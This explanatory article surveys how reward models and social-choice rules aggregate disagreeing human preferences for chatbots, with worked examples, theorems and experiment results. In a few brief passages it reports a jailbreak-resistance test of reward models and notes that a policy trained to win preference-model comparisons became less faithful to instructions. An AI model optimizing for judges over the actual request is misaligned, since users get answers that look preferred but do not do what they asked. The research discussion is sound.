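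In tests on new prompts, two to four reward functions were enough to beat Halpern and colleagues' benchmark on all four data sets, and improvement tapered off after about six. The benchmark is a perfect single reward function that always picks the majority's choice, and it is easier to beat than it sounds. On a pair where the majority's share is q, its squared error is (1 − q)², while always predicting a 50–50 split gives an error of (q − ½)². The first minus the second is 0.75 − q, so the 50–50 prediction has the lower average error whenever the average majority is below 75%.

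| Data set | Who voted | Average votes per pair | Average majority | Always predicting 50–50 beats the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4.0 | 63% | Yes, by 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | Yes, barely |
| PersonalLLM | Ten reward models | 10 | 76% | No, barely |
| Reddit TL;DR | People | 7.6 | 84% | No |

The evaluation lacks a comparison with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, which also predicts graded shares. If one trained on the same shares matched new splits as well as the eight functions do, there would be little reason to think the functions had captured distinct preferences.

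Halpern and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 50 prompts and found that the functions ranked them differently, with the smallest differences on Reddit TL;DR. Functions trained on residuals would probably differ even if the residuals were noise, so this is weak evidence that they capture real viewpoints. The published examples, which the researchers picked by hand, differ mainly in style. All five of the functions shown selected cautious, neutral responses to a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts. One response stressed spiritual value, another stressed historical evidence, and a third was a single short sentence.

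Halpern and colleagues point out that matching how raters split on every pair also doesn't guarantee the right split among three or more responses. If half the raters hold ABC and half hold CBA, every pair splits evenly and B is nobody's favourite. If all six orderings are equally common, the pairs still split evenly, but B is the favourite of a third of raters. For the same reason, a function that scores caution highly on medical prompts need not represent the raters who want caution on legal ones. This matters more if a company lets users choose one function and keep it than if it draws a function at random for each request.

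### Richer features and cycles that no score can fit

Most developers still train a single reward model on everyone's votes. The model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates a score from that list. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that a richer embedding separates more responses but also exposes more comparisons that a single score can't reconcile.

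They measure how far a reward model falls short of predicting every share perfectly. For one pair, the extra loss from predicting q when the true share is p is

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Let p̃ be the average share over all the pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from this one. The total extra loss then splits exactly into two parts:

average of D(p, q) = average of D(p, p̃) + average of D(p̃, q).

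The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, comes from fitting the remaining shares with one score per embedding.

Their example has three responses in an even cycle, where response 1 beats response 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with a share of two thirds. Each response has two yes-or-no features: 1 has only the first, 2 has only the second, and 3 has both. If the embedding contains only the first feature, responses 1 and 3 look the same and must tie. Response 2 loses to 1 and beats 3, so its average share against them is one half. If the embedding contains both features, all three responses are distinct, but no scores can fit the cycle, so a reward model does best by giving all three the same score. The table gives the best achievable loss per pair of different responses.

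| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The second feature moves the loss from one column to the other and leaves the total unchanged. Dong and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which the best embedding may be neither the smallest nor the largest. But if a richer embedding keeps all the old features, the lowest achievable total cannot rise, because a reward model doesn't have to use the new ones.

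Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the total. The bound has an embedding part, which shrinks as features are added, and a cycle part, which tends to grow. The theorem applies only to reward models whose predicted share for each pair is no further from one half than p̃ is. Dong and colleagues call this restriction mild, but the ordinary best-fitting Bradley–Terry model violates it in the running example. With all three responses distinct, the raters' share for A over C is 0.45, so the theorem allows predictions between 0.45 and 0.55, but the model predicts 0.62.

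The agreement cost also reflects more than cycles. Dong and colleagues derive a lower bound on it from the sum of the log-odds around each triple. The earlier mixture of careful raters and coin-tossers therefore has an agreement cost too, although nobody in it holds a different ordering.

In their experiments, Dong and colleagues fitted one score to each set of items that an embedding could not distinguish. They used simulated votes from several types of rater, as well as real joke ratings, sushi rankings, and human votes on MT-Bench chatbot dialogues. Pretrained language models supplied the embeddings for the real data. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, as predicted. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

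That last result needs another explanation, because with nested embeddings and a complete fit the total could not have started to rise. The researchers calculated the losses for the real data on the full data sets, so poor predictions on new data are not the cause. They fitted the scores by gradient descent, which may have stopped too early, and the fit may also have weighted pairs differently from the final calculation. The example and the decomposition give no reason to keep an embedding small, though a developer can have other good reasons, such as limited data. They show that once an embedding separates all the responses, reducing any remaining misfit requires a different kind of model, such as a mixture.

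Dong and colleagues also consider repeated training, in which the responses that the reward model scores highest become more common in the next round's data. They show that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from round to round. If the process settles, every remaining response has the same reward.

### Whose votes the experiments used

Li, Halpern, Dong and their colleagues trained or fitted their models on 11 sets of votes between them.

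| Source of the votes | Data sets |
|---|---|
| People | MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR, jokes, sushi, MT-Bench |
| Reward models | PersonalLLM |
| An AI model's ratings on four criteria | UltraFeedback |
| Synthetic personas | Persona |
| Computer simulations | Li and colleagues' integer lists, Dong and colleagues' rater types |

People cast the votes in six of the 11 experiments, but those six used only pooled shares. The experiments that checked whether a method had found the right groups all used simulated groups, personas or criteria, as did Chidambaram and colleagues' simulation with three personalities. Using criteria in place of raters makes the test especially easy, because an AI model applies "honesty" in much the same way to every response, whereas a person may care about honesty in a news summary and hardly at all in a birthday poem.

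None of the 11 experiments tested whether the learned groups predict the votes of new people. Halpern and colleagues held out prompts, which shows whether a set of functions can predict how a population will split on new responses. That may be enough for a company that wants to know how many of its users will dislike an answer, but a company that wants to give each user a suitable chatbot needs to know which side of the split that user will be on.

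To test this, a developer would withhold all the votes of some raters, train the mixture on the others, use a few of each withheld rater's votes to estimate their group, and predict the rest. The developer should compare the results with those of a single reward model and a model that adjusts for simple rater traits, such as a preference for longer answers. If the groups are real, a few votes should improve predictions considerably. Suppose two equal groups have opposite preferences, and members of each vote with their group 80% of the time. A single reward model can do no better than 50% on a new rater, however much data it has. One earlier vote from that rater raises the mixture's accuracy to 68%, and three raise it to 74%. The maximum, reached when the rater's group is known, is 80%.

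## Turning several orderings into one decision

A fitted mixture describes how raters disagree, but choosing an item also requires deciding how much each group's preferences should count. In the running example, 45% of raters hold ABC, 30% hold BCA and 25% hold CAB, and reasonable rules produce different winners.

### Four rules for the same votes

The Borda rule chooses the item with the highest Borda score. The scores are 0.575 for A, 0.525 for B and 0.40 for C, so A wins.

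Kemeny's rule, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, chooses the ordering that agrees with the most votes. It scores each ordering by adding up the three pairwise shares that match it.

| Ordering | Matching shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.75 | 1.90 |
| BCA | 0.75 + 0.30 + 0.55 | 1.60 |
| BAC | 0.30 + 0.75 + 0.45 | 1.50 |
| CAB | 0.55 + 0.25 + 0.70 | 1.50 |
| ACB | 0.45 + 0.70 + 0.25 | 1.40 |
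| CBA | 0.25 + 0.55 + 0.30 | 1.10 |

The result is ABC, which overrules only the narrowest majority, the 55% who prefer C to A. When every pair has the same number of votes, Zhang and Chen's maximum-score method looks for the same ordering.

A maximal lottery chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no other item or lottery would beat it on average. Define the margin of a win as the winner's share minus the loser's. A beats B by 0.40, B beats C by 0.50 and C beats A by 0.10. In a cycle of three, each item's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

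A: 0.50, B: 0.10, C: 0.40.

These already add up to 1. We can check them by comparing the lottery with A. The lottery picks B 10% of the time and loses by 0.40, picks C 40% of the time and wins by 0.10, and otherwise picks A and ties. The average margin is −0.04 + 0.04 = 0. The average margins against B and C are also zero.

The final rule chooses the item that the fewest raters rank last. C is last for 45% of raters, A for 30% and B for 25%, so B wins.

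Each choice is open to an obvious objection. If A wins, 55% of raters would rather have C, and if B wins, 70% would rather have A. The lottery gives C a 40% chance because only C beats A, even though C has the fewest first places and the most last places.

### Reward training follows the Borda scores

Developers who train one reward model on everyone's votes have already chosen a rule, usually without meaning to. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda scores, given unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs and a separate score for each response. The proof is short:

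1. At the best fit, each response's average predicted share equals its average observed share, which is its Borda score. If the prediction were too low, raising the response's score would improve the fit.
2. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted share against every opponent, and also beats the lower-scoring response head to head.
3. The response with the higher score therefore has the higher Borda score.

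In the running example, the fitted shares for A are about 0.53 against B and 0.62 against C. Their average, 0.575, equals A's Borda score, even though both fitted shares are far from the actual vote shares.

The next stage of training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the standard formula, the trained chatbot gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and a larger β means stronger optimization. If A, B and C start out equally likely, their probabilities become 40%, 35% and 25% with β = 1, and 79%, 20% and 1% with β = 10.

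The Borda rule can also reject a majority's first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, red second and green last, and two rank red first, green second and blue last. Blue gets 60% of votes against each rival, so its Borda score is 0.60. Red gets 40% against blue and 100% against green, so it wins with a score of 0.70.

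If the three blue supporters falsely claimed to prefer green to red, red's score would fall to 0.40 and blue would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Borda scores do favour responses with broad support, which may be what a developer wants. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey, point out the usual objection, which is that bland responses can beat distinctive ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* illustrates this with three equal groups who judge summaries:

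| Group | Score for short | Score for medium | Score for long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

With Bradley–Terry voting, the medium summary wins 50.3% of votes against each of the others, so it has the highest Borda score even though its average score is the lowest. The lead is tiny, but strong optimization would still favour the medium summary.

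Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so they aren't guaranteed to produce even the Borda ranking. The survey describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model with fixed features can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. This can happen because the same parameters affect every comparison, so fitting the others well can mean getting the unanimous one wrong.

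### Votes don't show how much people care

Many people would rather maximize the average score across raters, but anonymous votes generally can't reveal it, however many there are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users are slightly annoyed by information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, but some need it to learn how they can afford college. If 80% of users each lose 1 point from seeing it and 20% each gain 10, showing it raises the average by 1.2 points, yet 80% of votes go against it. The votes would be the same if the 20% gained only 1 point each, but then showing it would lower the average.

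But they also prove that, under mild conditions, reward training ranks responses by average score if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This is roughly true when all raters share one ordering and differ only by noise. Groups with lasting differences can violate the independence assumption, because the same raters then depart from the average in related ways on several responses.

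Even when an analyst can recover each group's scores, averaging them assumes that a given score gap means the same benefit in each group.

### The winner depends on which pairs raters compare

The Borda theorem assumes an even spread of comparisons. Suppose raters cast 100 votes on A against C and 100 on B against C, but only 50 on A against B. A and B still appear in the same number of comparisons, so whichever has more wins gets the higher fitted score:

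A: 35 + 45 = 80 wins

B: 15 + 75 = 90 wins

B now wins, although no rater has changed their mind. A's best result is against B, so having fewer votes on that pair hurts A most. A and B tie when that pair has 75 votes. Below 12.5 votes, A also falls behind C, and the fitted ranking is BCA.

Any of the three items can win, depending on which pair is left out. Without A against C, the fitted ranking is ABC. Without A against B it is BCA, and without B against C it is CAB. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) make the same point about cycles in general.

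Near-copies of a response have a similar effect. If a chatbot produces two versions of C that differ only in wording, A's Borda score becomes (0.70 + 0.45 + 0.45)/3 = 0.53 and B's becomes (0.30 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.60, so B wins again. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours. Giving each version of C half weight restores A's score to 0.575, but in general the developer has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

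*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tests how common this sensitivity might be, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough to change the ranking. The surveys contain no pairwise votes, so the researchers inferred each political group's scores from its answers. The percentages therefore depend on their model of how people choose.

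### When reward training picks the majority's choice

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, seem to contradict the colour example. They prove that if each pair of responses gets exactly one vote, reward training gives the highest score to a response that beats all the others. If those votes form a complete ranking, reward training recovers it.

The two results are consistent because, with one vote per pair, every share is 0 or 1. A response's Borda score is then the fraction of its comparisons that it won, and a response that won them all must come first. But the theorem's "majority" for each pair is just the one rater who judged it, who may disagree with the majority of the population.

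Suppose a different random rater judges each pair of colours. Red beats both others with probability 0.40 × 1 = 0.40, and blue does with probability 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. The remaining 24% of the time, the three votes form a cycle and all the colours get the same reward. So red is still more likely to win than blue, even though 60% of people like blue best. If one rater judged all three pairs, the reward model would recover that rater's ordering, and blue would win 60% of the time.

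Xiao and colleagues think their result helps explain why reward training works well in practice. That seems too generous when raters disagree. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts. If it treats them alike, their single votes average to vote shares between 0 and 1, and the Borda theorem applies again.

To follow the population's majorities, a developer can collect several votes on each pair and train a reward model on the majority verdict alone. Xiao and colleagues prove that the model then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat, which is the Copeland rule. For example, when blue beats two rivals, red beats one and green beats none, blue wins. In the running example, each item beats one rival, so all three get the same reward, and the majority labels omit the margins that might have broken the tie. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, many developers already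 reduce votes to majority labels.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid giving each response a score. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a preference model that takes two responses to a prompt and predicts the share of raters who prefer the first.
2. Have the chatbot write one response and an opponent write another. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current chatbot and the chatbot before training.
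3. Use the predicted share for the chatbot's response as its reward, and update the chatbot.
4. Repeat, aiming for a chatbot that no opponent beats on average.

Such a chatbot is a Nash equilibrium, since neither side could do better by changing how it responds. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that for each prompt this equilibrium is the maximal lottery, assuming raters with no preference pick at random. In practice, Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, so the result is a compromise between that chatbot and the lottery.

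Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on a small language model with 2,048 simulated votes about favourite colours. When three equal groups formed a cycle, a Nash method produced each colour about 33% of the time, while reward training almost always produced green. With the 60–40 split described earlier, reward training produced red and the Nash method produced blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, reward training switched to blue and the Nash method still produced blue. The experiment confirms that both methods behave as the theory predicts when the answer is a single word, but it doesn't show how they would behave on ordinary prompts, where the preference model may be wrong.

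The lottery also responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. With weights of 34% ABC, 33% BCA and 33% CAB, A has the highest Borda score. Moving one percentage point from ABC to BCA makes B the winner, and strong reward training would switch almost completely from A to B. The lottery's probabilities for A, B and C would change only from 34%, 32% and 34% to 34%, 34% and 32%. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that the Nash solution better reflects the diversity of human preferences.

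That argument works for cycles but not for most disagreements. If one response beats every other, the maximal lottery always chooses it, even if 40% of raters rank it last. In the colour example, the 40% who prefer red never get it. Even within a cycle, the lottery's probabilities don't match the sizes of the groups. In the running example, 30% of raters like B best, but the lottery chooses it with a probability of only 10%.

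A stronger argument for the lottery is its worst-case average score. Suppose each rater's scores lie between 0 and 1, and a score gap of g gives log-odds of ηg, so a larger η means more consistent votes. Halpern and colleagues' survey reports a theorem by Gölz and colleagues for anonymous data with one vote per rater. When η is large, any rule can fall short of the best achievable average by a factor of about η/2 in the worst case. The maximal lottery never does worse than this, but reward training without a penalty can fall short by a factor of at least about η. At η = 10, the lottery's average might be only about a fifth of the best one, so the guarantee is weak, even though no rule has a better one.

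### A leader and a follower

Some products need a consistent answer, but a lottery gives different users different answers to the same question. Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which one policy, the Leader, answers first, and a second, the Follower, sees that answer and tries to beat it. This is called a Stackelberg game, after an economic model in which firms move in turn.

The Leader does best by choosing the item whose worst pairwise share is highest. In the running example:

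- A's worst share is 0.45, against C.
- B's worst share is 0.30, against A.
- C's worst share is 0.25, against B.

The Leader therefore chooses A and the Follower replies with C. If the user rejects C as well, the Follower replies to C with B, so all three items appear within three answers.

Pásztor and colleagues compare the methods on an even three-way cycle, with a user who keeps asking until their favourite appears. The Leader and Follower show it within two answers 67% of the time and always within three. Independent draws from the maximal lottery show it within two answers 56% of the time and within three 70% of the time. In the running example, the Leader and Follower show 45%, 70% and 100% of users their favourite within one, two and three answers, compared with 36%, 55% and 67% for the lottery.

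Much of this advantage comes from not repeating answers. Showing A, B and C in that order would satisfy 45%, 75% and 100%, without any game. The Follower also explores only when something beats the current answer. In the colour example, the Leader chooses blue and the Follower has no better reply than blue, so a user who wants red is no better off.

In experiments with a small Qwen model, the Leader and a Nash-trained chatbot were evenly matched. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time and the Nash chatbot's 59.4% of the time. However, a preference model judged these comparisons, and the training had optimized for the same kind of judgement. The Follower also had a first draft to revise. On a larger model, the Follower's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.6%, compared with 35.0% for the Leader, but its accuracy at following checkable instructions was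 61.9%, compared with the Leader's 71.7%. Revising answers to win preference comparisons may have made them less faithful to the request.

### Protecting the worst-off group

All the rules so far can leave a small group with something it strongly dislikes. MaxMin-RLHF instead maximizes the lowest group reward. In the Pell Grant example, showing the information lowers each high-income user's reward by 1 point, while hiding it lowers each low-income user's by 10, so the rule favors showing it. It also favors a response worth 2 points to everyone over one worth 3 to half of users and 1 to the other half, although their averages are equal.

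Suppose each group in the running example gets 2, 1 or 0 points when its first, second or third choice is picked. Each item is one group's last choice, so picking any single item leaves some group with 0. But a lottery with equal probabilities gives every group an average of 1. No lottery does better for the worst-off group, because the three groups' averages always add up to 3.

That calculation doesn't use the groups' sizes, so the answer would be the same if 98% of raters held ABC. This is attractive if a small group has an urgent need. But Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to a small group could be dangerous if its view is extreme. The rule is also risky when the groups come from a fitted mixture, since some of the smallest may exist only because the model's assumptions about noise are wrong.

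A more basic problem is that votes don't show which group is worst off. Suppose group 1 scores A at 4 and B at 1, while group 2 scores A at 2 and B at 3. The lowest score is 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A. Now add 5 to both of group 1's scores. Its votes stay the same, because they depend only on the gap between its two scores, but the lowest score is now 2 for A and 3 for B, so the rule picks B. The average favours A by 1 point either way. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this problem. It recommends the plain average because unequal weights would need strong justification.

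A developer can choose the zero point, for example by giving the original chatbot's answer a score of 0 in every group. The rule then protects the group that gains least from the change, which is easier to defend than comparing arbitrary scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related form of caution that doesn't need labelled groups. Their model gives each response a range of possible scores, and the developer judges each response by the bottom 1% of its range. They trained the model on a mix of votes for helpful responses and votes for harmless ones, without labelling which were which. They then measured how often it preferred the harmful response when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is designed to get past a chatbot's safety training.

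| Model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Caution more than halved the failure rate without reducing this model's accuracy on helpfulness. But the disagreement here came from two sets of instructions, and the developer already knew that safety should take priority. Where raters disagree about politics or taste, avoiding anything with a low score could rule out any distinctive response.

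### Giving each group its own model

The conflict disappears if each group can have its own answer. In the running example, a separate chatbot for each group would give each of A, B and C to the people who like it best. This suits questions of style, where one user's choice doesn't affect anyone else.

But the system has to identify which group a user belongs to. Each group has a different favourite, so a user placed in the wrong group won't get theirs. Giving everyone A satisfies 45% of users, so the system must place more than 45% of users in the right group to do better.

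Some decisions can't be divided among groups. A self-driving car's choice in the Moral Machine affects pedestrians as well as its owner, so letting each owner choose which group's ordering the car follows wouldn't resolve the disagreement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* suggests that a single policy may also be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference. For example, if one group of raters ranks Denver as the third largest city in the United States, giving them a chatbot that agrees wouldn't benefit anyone.

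Halpern and colleagues' survey also raises the concern that personalization could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A company can reduce this risk by showing several groups' answers side by side, though this makes the response longer.

### Sampling groups in proportion to their weight

If the company can't identify a user's group, it can pick a group at random for each request and answer as that group would prefer. In the running example, A appears 45% of the time, B 30% and C 25%. Xiao and colleagues propose this as a training target and call it group preference matching. The company could also pick at random from the eight reward functions in pairwise calibrated rewards for each request.

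The method preserves minority views, which is useful for creative work or for showing the range of opinion. It also gives raters little reason to lie. If the system draws one rater and follows that rater's first choice, misreporting can only make the result worse for that rater.

For an individual user, however, it often does worse than a fixed choice. The chance that a random user gets their favourite is

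0.45² + 0.30² + 0.25² = 0.355,

compared with 0.45 if everyone gets A. The method also ignores compromises. If half of raters hold ABC and half hold CBA, it never chooses B, even if everyone finds B nearly as good as their favourite. And a group with a weight of 1% gets 1% of the answers, including on questions where its answer would be harmful or false. A company would need to filter out unacceptable answers first, and deciding what is unacceptable requires yet another rule.

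### Which rules need the mixture

| Rule | Choice in the running example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | A | Pairwise shares |
| Kemeny | ABC | Pairwise shares |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | The winner of each pair |
| Maximal lottery | A 50%, B 10%, C 40% | Pairwise shares |
| Leader and Follower | A, then C, then B | Pairwise shares |
| Fewest last places | B | How many raters rank each item last |
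| Sampling by weight | A 45%, B 30%, C 25% | How many raters rank each item first |
| Worst-off group | One third each, with 2, 1 and 0 points | Each group's scores on a common scale |
| Separate models | Each group's favourite | The groups, and each user's group |

For the first five rules, fitting a mixture is unnecessary if every pair has plenty of votes. When votes are scarce, fitting one can still help by improving the estimated shares.

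The other four rules depend on information that different mixtures with the same pairwise shares can disagree about. For example, these two mixtures of error-free orderings both match the running example's shares with 10% errors:

| Mixture | A last | B last | C last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% ABC, 24% BCA, 20% CAB, 10% CBA | 34% | 20% | 46% |
| 36% ABC, 24% BCA, 30% CAB, 10% BAC | 24% | 30% | 46% |

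B has the fewest last places in the first mixture, and A has the fewest in the second. A developer who fitted the pooled shares could therefore choose either A or B, depending on which mixture the software happened to find.

Asking raters directly is often easier than fitting a mixture. To sample by first choices, a developer can show raters all three items and ask which is best, and to avoid last places, the developer can ask which is worst. A long list of items would need a different design. The worst-off rule needs more than rankings, because even complete rankings don't put different people's scores on a common scale. Numerical ratings might, if a 7 from one rater means the same as a 7 from another.
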